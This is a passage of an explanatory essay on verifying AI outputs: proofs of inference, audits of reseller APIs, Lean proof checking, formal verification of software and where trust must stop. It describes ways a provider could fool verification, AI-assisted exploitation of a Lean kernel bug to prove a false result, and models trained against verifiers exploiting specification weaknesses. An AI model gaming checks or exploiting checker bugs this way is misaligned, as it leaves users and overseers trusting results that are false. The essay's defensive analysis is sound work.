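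In a test with four models and 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from a different one. It also detected hidden instructions, including one to always praise tacos. However, a method with an error rate of about 0.15% could still make no errors in 2,000 independent trials. TOPLOC is weaker at detecting subtle changes, and the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference was small.

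Activation-DiFR, a related method from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection that the provider and verifier share. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly.

Both methods have a more basic weakness. They show that the promised model processed the reply, but not that it generated it. A provider can generate "57 mL/min" with a cheaper model, or type it by hand, then run the promised model over the finished text once and send a valid fingerprint. This costs less than generating the reply with the promised model. Also checking the tokens under a shared seed closes much of this gap, because text from another source is unlikely to keep matching the tokens the promised model would sample with that seed.

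### Checks that don't need a powerful computer

The methods described so far require a verifier that can run the model. A hospital probably can't run a large model, but several proposals let it check a small part of the computation instead. These checks require much less computation than full proofs of inference, though each relies on an additional assumption.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to all of a run's activations in a Merkle tree. The weights have a commitment too. The verifier then picks a random number in the model's output and traces a random path back to the input, one layer at a time. At each layer it checks that

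$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation on the path, the $a_i$ are the activations that feed into it, the $w_{ij}$ are the committed weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Checking one activation at random would be simpler, but in their experiments the differences between models typically appeared only in later layers, so a single check would often miss them.

The extra assumption is *trace separation*, which means that if two models' outputs differ enough, their activations must also differ so widely that a random path will reveal it. Experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B supported this assumption, and the provider's work took milliseconds instead of minutes. Anchuri and colleagues also tried three ways of forging activations, and none passed.

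But the assumption covers a provider that runs another model, not one that tampers with the right model's output. If a forger changes one activation in a layer of 10,000, a random path has a one in 10,000 chance of passing through it. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the problem of securing language models against arbitrary cheating. The check also reveals some weights and activations, which the provider of a closed model might not accept.

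*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomial commitments, and the verifier checks the layers that matter most for the output. For LLaMA2, this added 0.97% to the inference time for the provider and 0.12% for the verifier, which doesn't need a GPU. The commitment prevents the provider from changing the activations afterwards, but the evidence that they came from an honest run is statistical and depends on which positions the verifier inspects. The scheme needs a trusted party to set it up, because anyone who keeps the secret used in the setup could forge the evidence. It also uses elliptic curves, so the cryptographic findings of December 2026 may affect it.

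A third approach works only if the customer already encrypts its prompts in a way that lets the provider run the model without reading them. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) hide three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and compare the model's scores at those positions with stored values. Ordinary GPU rounding changed the scores by at most 10.9 in total, while even a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the provider has about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions. However, it can usually skip the work for one token without being detected. The customer also has to trust both the encryption and whoever computed the stored values, and this kind of encryption is slow.

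### When two providers disagree

A customer who can't check a computation can pay two providers to run it and call in a referee if their answers differ. Cryptographers call this *refereed delegation*. *Verde* (2025) adapts it to large neural networks.

Suppose one provider tells the pharmacist "67 mL/min" and the other says "57 mL/min", and both say they used the same weights, request and seed. The referee doesn't have to rerun the model:

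1. The providers compare their records of the run to find the first step at which they disagree. Here it is the step that produced the number.
2. Within that step, they find the first operation, such as one matrix multiplication, for which they agree on the inputs but not on the result.
3. The referee computes that operation and rejects the provider whose result is wrong.

If each comparison halves the part of the computation still in dispute, ten comparisons are enough to search about 1,000 operations. In Verde, the referee uses about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

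This works only if at least one provider is honest. If both secretly use the same cheap model, or one copies the other's answer, their answers match and no dispute reaches the referee. The customer should therefore choose providers with different owners and, ideally, a reason to expose each other.

Honest providers must also get identical results, or differences in rounding would cause disputes between them. Verde includes a library called RepOps that makes operations produce the same bits on different hardware. Its total overhead is less than tenfold, which Verde compares with 10,000-fold for cryptographic proofs, though FlashProve has since narrowed the gap considerably. To use this method, a company with a closed model would have to let a second party run it.

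### Testing a service from outside

A customer without the weights or the provider's cooperation can judge a service only by its replies. There are two main ways to do this.

*Fingerprinting* identifies a model from patterns in its answers. LLMmap, a widely used tool, sends a set of chosen questions, turns the answers into a list of numbers and finds the known model whose answers are closest. *Model equality testing* sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to the official one, then measures how much the two sets of replies differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the tester shuffles all the replies together, splits them at random and measures again, many times. If the real difference is larger than in 95% of the random splits, the tester concludes that the two services behave differently, but the test doesn't show why.

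*Real Money, Fake Models* used both methods to audit unofficial resellers, which it calls *shadow APIs*. The researchers began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences and found 21 that used such a service. They searched GitHub for other projects containing these services' web addresses, added any new services they found and repeated the search. They identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers.

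They tested only three of the services, with eight models each, between September and December 2025. The 11 endpoints that failed the fingerprint check make up 45.83% of the 24. The researchers also tried both methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, so that they knew which model was running:

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
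| Model equality testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints should fail, so chance alone can't explain 11 failures. But that rate comes from only three honest and three dishonest endpoints, and some of the matches are odd. In four of them, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same company, which would be unlikely to save the service money. In two others, an endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model that small shouldn't come so close, so either the service ran something else or the fingerprint was wrong. The audit is good evidence that these services often don't deliver what they advertise, but weaker evidence about which models they run.

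Quality dropped most at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On questions from US medical licensing exams, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the three services averaged about 37%, and the worst fell 47.21 percentage points short of the official score. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model but disabled or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. Shortened prompts or wrong settings could also explain the drop. One service's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both identity tests on the mathematics questions but scored 40 points below the official version. For a pharmacist, these failures matter more than a substitute model that performs equally well.

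Good scores don't establish identity either. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini appeared to be serving Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that trails the real GPT-4o-mini by less than two points on a test of graduate-level science. A customer who tried only that test would probably not notice such a swap. A model trained to imitate another closely enough could also pass both of the audit's identity tests.

Readers can't be sure that the results in the 187 papers came from the models the papers name. The papers may still be right. The audit didn't repeat their experiments, and nobody can now test what the services were running at the time.

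### What a sample of audits can show

Suppose a hospital sends many requests to one service and wants to know whether some of the replies come from another model. It picks replies at random and audits them with a method that, for the moment, never makes a mistake. If a share $p$ of all replies comes from another model, the chance that $n$ audits miss every one of them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 5\%$, 58 audits miss the substitution 5.1% of the time and 59 miss it 4.85% of the time. Smaller shares take many more audits, roughly 3 divided by $p$:

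| Share of replies from another model | Audits needed to miss it less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

After 59 clean audits, the hospital has good evidence that the service substitutes fewer than 5% of its replies. A service that substitutes 2% would still pass all 59 audits 30% of the time. If the pharmacist's reply wasn't one of the 59, nobody has checked it, and it could be a substitute.

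Real audits can also wrongly flag honest replies. If each audit has a 3% chance of doing this, 59 audits of an honest service will produce at least one false alarm 83% of the time. The average would be 1.8 alarms, compared with 4.6 for a service that substitutes 5% of its replies. Either service could easily produce the same number of alarms, so the hospital would need several hundred audits to tell them apart, and a rule fixed in advance for how many alarms are too many.

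As with random proofs, the provider mustn't be able to predict which replies the hospital will check. Fingerprint questions are often recognisable, so a provider can send them to the right model while using a cheaper one for other requests. Recomputation avoids this problem because the hospital can choose which replies to check after receiving them. It should choose from all its requests, since a sample taken only in the morning wouldn't catch a provider that switches models at night.

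The best way to check a particular reply is to recompute it. With the same seed, software and hardware, and batch-invariant kernels, the verifier should get identical tokens, so a mismatch is strong evidence that something was different. A match is weaker evidence of which model ran, because a cheaper model might also have written "67 mL/min, provided his creatinine is stable". Even then, the pharmacist has received the same words the promised model would have written.

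## Correctness: whether the output is right

A reply can match what the promised model would have written and still be wrong. People use "correct" in three senses:

1. The provider carried out the computation correctly, running the stated model on the stated request.
2. The output meets a specification.
3. The output is true, or fit for the use that someone wants to make of it.

Execution evidence supports only the first. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) accordingly lists proofs of inference among the methods for proving properties other than correctness.

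In the pharmacist's case, the specification is the Cockcroft–Gault formula. For a man, it gives

$$\frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight}}{72\times\text{creatinine}}=\frac{(140-60)\times72}{72\times1.2}\approx 66.7\ \text{mL/min}.$$

Suppose the reply is "80 mL/min", with the provider's signature and a valid proof of inference. The evidence is genuine, but the reply overstates the man's clearance by 20%. It would be correct if his creatinine were 1.0. The pharmacist can confirm a reply of "66.7 mL/min" by doing the calculation, even if it is unsigned and comes from an unknown source.

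But 66.7 may still be the wrong number to dose by. The formula assumes the patient's creatinine is stable. If his kidneys failed this morning, creatinine will build up in his blood over the next few days, but a sample from the first hours may still show 1.2. The formula then gives 66.7 while his actual clearance is close to zero. The arithmetic is right, so checking it won't reveal the problem. The pharmacist needs a fact that isn't in the request, such as yesterday's result.

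| Reply | Right computation? | Meets the formula? | Fit for dosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, signed and proved | Yes | No | No |
| 66.7, unsigned, creatinine stable | Unknown | Yes | Probably |
| 66.7, signed and proved, kidneys failing | Yes | Yes | No |

Even in a stable patient, the formula only estimates clearance, and measuring it from a day's urine might give 58. The estimate of 66.7 could still be the better number for dosing if the drug's maker based its dosing table on the formula.

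### Outputs that anyone can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,051 by trial division means trying 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check has to match the question, though. "1 × 8,051" also multiplies out correctly, so a checker who wants prime factors must also test that each factor is prime.

A proposed solution to a set of constraints can also be checked. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser who checks a model's conference schedule against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, checking a single requirement at random has only a one in 20 chance of finding the conflict, so it's better to check all 20. Random checks work well only when an error would show up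 in many of the possible checks, as in Freivalds' test for matrix products.

Checking a schedule for conflicts shows whether it has any, but not whether it is the best schedule. Checking that no better schedule exists can be far harder.

Programs are harder to check because they have to work on inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose the pharmacist asks for a program that calculates clearance for men, and the model returns this:

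```
def clearance(age, weight, creatinine):
    return (140 - age) / creatinine
```

The program ignores the patient's weight. It still gives the right answers for the man of 60 (66.7) and the man of 80 (50), because both weigh 72 kg and the weight cancels the 72 in the formula. It is also right for both men with a creatinine of 1.8. The error appears with a man of 60 who weighs 90 kg and has a creatinine of 1.2, for whom the program again gives 66.7 but the formula gives 83.3. The four passed tests were weak evidence because they all used a weight of 72 kg.

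*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies correctness in small neural networks that researchers can convert into readable Python. A perfect score on a sample of test inputs doesn't guarantee correctness, so the paper uses a formal verifier to search for inputs that break the specification. On a counting task, adding training examples with larger counts produced programs that were right on every input in the range the verifier checked. That range was small because verification takes a lot of computation.

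### How Lean checks a proof

A proof can cover inputs that no test will ever reach, provided someone checks the proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$". Checking such a list requires no understanding, so a computer can do it. Nesterov adds that mathematicians have hardly ever written their proofs this way.

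The language Lean makes this idea practical. It treats a statement as a *type*, the programming term for a kind of data, and a proof as a piece of data of that type. Here is a short theorem with its proof:

```
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop) :
    (P → Q) → (Q → R) → P → R :=
  fun f g p => g (f p)
```

The second line is the statement: if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R. The last line is the proof, a function with three inputs. `f` turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, `g` turns any proof of Q into a proof of R, and `p` is a proof of P. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that makes the final check, works through the function:

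1. `f` accepts proofs of P, and `p` is one, so `f p` is a proof of Q.
2. `g` accepts proofs of Q, so `g (f p)` is a proof of R.
3. The whole function therefore has the type in the statement, and the kernel accepts it.

The kernel would have rejected the proof `f (g p)`, because `g` needs a proof of Q and `p` proves only P.

For longer theorems, people and AI models use other software to generate the function. Bugs in that software are tolerable because the kernel checks whatever it produces. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, concludes that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, since a model that produces nonsense just has to try again. A proof that passes the check is equally good whoever wrote it, so a signature on it helps only to settle who gets the credit.

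Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports a proof that a reader could hardly check without software. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Experts needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original proof, which was 129 pages long. Readers of the Lean version don't have to read the code, but they do have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem. According to Anthropic, the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A *comparator*, a tool that checks whether a proof proves the intended theorem, confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

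Lean's kernel is a trust anchor, and it has had bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to an account that forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it exploited an error in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

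Using the comparator didn't prevent the attack, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have this bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. In September, Lean reported fixes for three soundness problems that adversarial testing with AI had found.

An honest author is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, so these cases hardly weaken the evidence for ordinary proofs. They weaken it more when an author deliberately searches for kernel bugs, and such authors now include AI models pushed to produce a proof. Anyone who has kept the proof file can recheck it with the repaired kernel.

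### When the statement is not what someone meant

The kernel checks only that the proof proves the statement. A university lecture, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, warns that a statement can have too many constraints or be *vacuous*, meaning that no case satisfies its conditions. For example, the theorem "for every patient with a creatinine below zero, the program follows the Cockcroft–Gault formula" is true of any program, because no such patient exists. If the theorem instead covers only men who weigh 72 kg, it is true of the faulty program above.

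In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the company Succinct used Claude to formalise 30 pages of arguments about a cryptographic tool in Lean. The check found a mistake in the original paper, where one protocol met only a slightly weaker standard of zero knowledge than stated. But Claude also made mistakes in the formal statements, which Lean could not catch. It repeatedly swapped the order of "for every" and "there exists", which is like confusing "every patient has a safe dose" with "one dose is safe for every patient". It also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would.

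People at Succinct therefore spent most of their time reviewing definitions and statements. The project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with about ten times for a typical formalisation by hand. Dalal recommends writing the statements by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

It isn't clear how reliably models write specifications in general, partly because specifications are hard to judge. In one evaluation summarised by ScienceToStartup, Claude's specifications were arguably valid for 98.8% of programming problems, while stricter automatic scoring accepted 81.3%.

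Correctness is easiest to specify for famous theorems. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, kruer points out that mathematicians have examined the statements of these theorems for decades, whereas most other work has no such specification, and writing one can take more effort than the work itself. kruer's anecdotal figure for a typical processor project is about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. The pharmacist's case is somewhere in between, because the formula is easy to formalise but "a safe dose for this man" isn't.

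### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash.

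Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the team automatically converted existing tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 MB could make the program fail. This was a sensible way to get specifications because Claude didn't choose what it had to prove.

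The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug let certain inputs overflow a block of memory in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some of the proofs cover the code as Claude repaired it, so they don't apply to unpatched copies.

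EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope of the theorems, which the left column below summarises:

| What the theorems cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points | Functions that no entry point reaches |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor | The same library compiled for another type of processor |
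| A mathematical model of the processor and of Linux | Any difference between the model and a real machine |
| Normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check | Whether the library computes the right result |

The last row matters most for correctness. If the pharmacist's faulty program had a similar proof, its author would have had to handle a creatinine of zero, which causes a division by zero. The proof would not have caught the missing weight, because a wrong number doesn't crash the program. The team went further in one case, where Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

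Proving things about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. But most servers don't use RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete program on x86, which is much more common but harder to model. The companies believe it is the first published proof of its kind.

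Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that users of such proofs still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, and proposes naming the properties proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software". This proposal seems right, because "123 verified libraries" can lead readers to assume that the libraries work correctly, which is a much larger claim.

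In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point about a case in which Claude formalised some of Anthropic's own code and produced 16 bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but say the exercise doesn't establish that the remaining code is correct.

### Models that prove their own answers

Ideally, a model would supply a proof with every answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, turn this into a definition. First, someone writes a verification algorithm $V$ for a particular kind of question. $V$ must be sound, so that no model can get it to accept a wrong answer except with a small probability $s$. A model is then *β-self-proving* if

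$$\Pr\big[V \text{ accepts the model's answer and proof}\big] \ge \beta,$$

where the probability covers questions from a stated source as well as any randomness in the model and in $V$.

The guarantee about the model holds only on average, so the model may fail to prove its answer to the pharmacist's particular question. The guarantee about $V$ holds for every question and every model, including a deceptive one. A user can therefore rely on an accepted answer without knowing how good the model is, but a rejected answer may be right or wrong.

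Amit and colleagues tested this on a simple task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

$$84\times(-1)+30\times3=6.$$

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 84, which equals 6, so it can't be larger than 6. A model that answers 3 can't supply a valid proof, because every sum of multiples of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6. With this method, $s$ is zero.

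The researchers trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None attempted |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that also show intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

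In the second row, the model gave the right answer without a valid proof for more than a third of the pairs, so proving an answer was clearly a separate skill from finding it. Including the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find such divisors, in the model's examples helped most. The resulting model could also prove answers that took more steps than its examples had shown.

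The demonstration used a task that needs no language model, since Euclid's algorithm solves it quickly and always correctly. The method also requires a separate model for each kind of question, and someone has to write a sound verifier for each. The verifier for the pharmacist's sum would be the formula itself, so the proof would add nothing.

The training method has had more influence than the model. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large models, as an implementation of their method. Training with a verifier may make a model right more often, but the guarantee for a single answer comes from running the verifier on that answer. Without that check, a user can rely only on the model's average accuracy.

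Training against a verifier can also reward a model for exploiting weaknesses in the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which trains models to write programs with proofs, therefore audits the submitted code and lets the audit overrule the verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) instead uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check, without changing the answer. The second model can then learn to write checkable proofs without making the first worse at solving problems.

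### Summaries, forecasts and advice

Most tasks people give models have no full specification, but people can often write a partial one. A reader can split a summary into separate claims and check each one against the original, and a method called FActScore automates this. This finds false statements but not omissions. If a summary of the man's notes leaves out that his creatinine doubled overnight, every sentence may still be accurate. The hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what any summary must include, such as allergies, current drugs and recent changes in kidney function.

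A single event rarely shows whether a forecast was good. If a model gives a patient a 30% chance of needing a different dose within a month, either outcome is compatible with that forecast, so the evidence has to come from a record of many forecasts. If the model gives 100 independent events a 30% chance each, about 30 should happen, and anything from about 20 to 40 could easily be due to chance. If 60 happen, the model's forecasts are too low. A good record supports the next forecast only if the record covers similar patients.

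*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can check a company's claim about such a record without repeating all the work. To detect an error of 5 percentage points in a claimed average, the company evaluates about 400 outputs and the auditor about 20 of them, ignoring constant factors. The company and the auditor may judge some outputs differently, especially on questions of safety or ethics, where people dispute whether a right answer exists. If they disagree completely on 3% of outputs and agree on the rest, the method can detect only errors larger than 6 percentage points.

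Advice also depends on what the person wants. Whether the man should take the drug at all may depend on how much he minds its side effects, and a formula can't answer that question. The pharmacist can still check the facts, including the dose range and interactions with his other drugs.

For the parts that nobody can check directly, the usual evidence is cited sources, agreement between models and expert review.

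A reader can check whether a cited source exists, supports the claim, and is reliable and current. A model that accurately quotes an outdated dosing guideline can still give bad advice. A model's explanation of its answer is less useful than a citation, because it may not reflect how the model reached that answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept wrong but convincing answers.

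Agreement between models is much weaker evidence of correctness if the models share errors. Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong at most about 0.14% of the time. Suppose instead that half of each model's errors come from the same 5% of questions, on which all three give the same wrong answer, and the rest are independent. A unanimous answer is then wrong almost 6% of the time, so consulting two more models removes less than half of the risk.

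Models can share errors because they learned from similar text. Even very different models receive the same request, so they all lack whatever information the user leaves out. If the pharmacist asks three models about the man whose kidneys failed this morning but doesn't mention the failure, all three may correctly calculate 66.7 from the information given. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because at least one of two conflicting answers to the same calculation must be wrong.

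A model can't reliably judge whether another model's answer is correct either. Zhang and colleagues note that model judges can favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judges wrote them. When the researchers had one model question another on difficult exam problems, the answers left unrevised were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example of a checking model that labelled an answer incorrect but endorsed it in its written feedback.

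Expert review is the best of the three for judging fitness for use because an expert can notice that the question itself is incomplete. An experienced pharmacist, for example, will ask whether the creatinine has changed before doing any arithmetic. But experts get tired and make mistakes. A reviewer who gets each of 20 separate checks right 99% of the time has only an 82% chance of getting all 20 right. Smaller checks are easier to do well, but splitting up the work can hide problems that are noticeable only in the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each judge saw one step of an argument and the combined verdict was unreliable.

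Experts can also miss deliberate deception. kruer gives the example of the xz backdoor, malicious code that a contributor added to a widely used compression tool despite human review. A model's mistakes are usually not deliberate, but they can be just as plausible. As a simple precaution, reviewers can write down their own answer before reading the model's. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that making people think for themselves first reduces overreliance on AI more than giving them explanations does.

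## Where verification should stop

The pharmacist can confirm "67 mL/min" with a calculator, but the calculator could be faulty, the book with the formula could contain a misprint, and the lab could have measured the creatinine wrongly. Someone could check each of these, but the other instruments and books they used might also be wrong.

Cryptographic evidence also depends on things that somebody must check or trust. A signature relies on a key, and somebody has to confirm who owns it. Remote attestation relies on a chip maker's root key. A proof of inference relies on the program that checks it and the specification its designers wrote. Checking any of these requires another checker, which must itself be checked, until somebody accepts a trust anchor without further evidence. Since this is unavoidable, the practical questions are which anchors to accept and how much effort to put into checking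 them first.

### A compiler with a hidden password

The classic form of the problem comes from a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, describes an attack through a compiler that is itself written in the language it compiles:

1. Thompson changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. The login program's source code still looked clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code could find the change.
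2. Thompson then made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself.
3. After compiling and installing this version, Thompson could delete both changes from the source code. The clean source now produced a compromised compiler every time.

Reading all the source code would not reveal a backdoor that exists only in the compiler's binary. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that a backdoor in a processor's microcode would be even harder to find.

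Few people can follow that advice, but a later PhD dissertation, cited in a note to an annotated edition of Thompson's lecture, offers a partial defence. In outline, the investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden Trojan horse and builds are reproducible, the final program should match the suspect compiler's binary byte for byte. The investigator still has to assume that the two compilers don't share a Trojan horse, but that is a much weaker assumption than trusting either one alone.

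An ordinary mistake can create the same kind of gap. FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that all three agree. Somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand, and Anthropic supplies an interactive visualiser to help. Nobody has reported a disagreement among the three versions, but a customer who relies on a FlashProve proof is also relying on that comparison.

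### DeMillo and Lipton's argument

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton returned to the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026. They argue that a machine check can't replace the social process for three reasons, which they call specification, regress and utility.

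The specification premise is that someone must translate a conjecture into a formal statement before a machine can prove it, and the translation may be wrong. An example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. Euler assumed solids without holes or cavities but had no formal way to say so. Without that assumption the formula fails, since the total is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cubic cavity.

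Good evidence supports this premise. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, since this one would at least stop anyone from proving it.

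Even finding the relevant definitions can take work. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena reports that the file stating the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of code, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence for the statement's correctness is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would often have made the theorem false.

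Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, explain why software can't close this gap completely. A program can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question. Somebody then has to confirm that this version matches the question too, so the process always ends with a person's judgement about what the question means.

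A Lean check can also support a theorem without supporting the published argument for it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is still true, but the Lean check isn't evidence that each step of the written proof is sound.

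DeMillo and Lipton take the specification premise too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure for truly interesting theorems. Lean has accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. DeMillo and Lipton's own example also counts against relying on human readers alone, because by their account mathematicians took another hundred years to settle the definition Euler needed.

The regress premise is that a machine check only moves the need for trust into software. DeMillo and Lipton say a reader must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and Lean's kernel. But the reader doesn't need to trust the model's reasoning, since the kernel checks the finished proof however the model found it. The reader needs to trust the translation only for the statement and its definitions.

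DeMillo and Lipton's argument about shared libraries is stronger. Any statement follows from a false one, so a single undetected flaw in a widely used library could let false theorems through everywhere. The supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026 showed that this can start with a kernel bug. DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts, but this is weak evidence against Lean because, according to Xena, the three papers that OpenAI retracted over a sign error had no Lean code.

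According to the utility premise, an unreadable proof has limited use even if the statement, the software and the proof are all perfect, because it conveys only one bit of information, that the theorem is true. A student can't learn a technique from it and apply it elsewhere. This is a serious complaint in mathematics, but it doesn't carry over to most practical decisions. A hospital that uses a software library, for example, wants to know whether a malformed file can crash the library, and one reliable bit is enough for that.

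### Why a small checker helps

Reducing how much people must trust is worthwhile even if they must always trust something. Lean's kernel has thousands of lines of code, while Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million. Experts can examine the kernel once and use it to check every later proof. A mistake in a proof then does no harm unless a kernel bug lets it through.

Kallel and El Louadi measured a similar reduction in ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, and the statements a person had to read took up 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But those statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, and an expert had to compare each one with the usual meaning. One result, a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes, was still in dispute four weeks later even though its statement was only 223 lines long.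 OpenAI's records listed the whole project as reviewed by AI agents. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that engineering can reduce how much must be audited but cannot supply the auditor.

Wide use also means that one bug in a kernel affects everyone who relies on it. A second, independently written kernel reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, as the false Collatz proof showed.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is a fair description, but it's still better to rely on an authority whose work thousands of people can test than on one that nobody has examined.

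### A rule for stopping

The regress has no natural end, so the reason to stop has to come from the decision that the evidence serves. A workable rule has four steps:

1. Name the decision.
2. Name the claim that it depends on.
3. Gather evidence for that claim.
4. Stop when another check would cost more than the loss it is expected to avert.

If $p$ is the probability that something is wrong, $d$ the chance that the check detects it in time, and $L$ the resulting loss, then a check is worth at most

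$$p \times d \times L.$$

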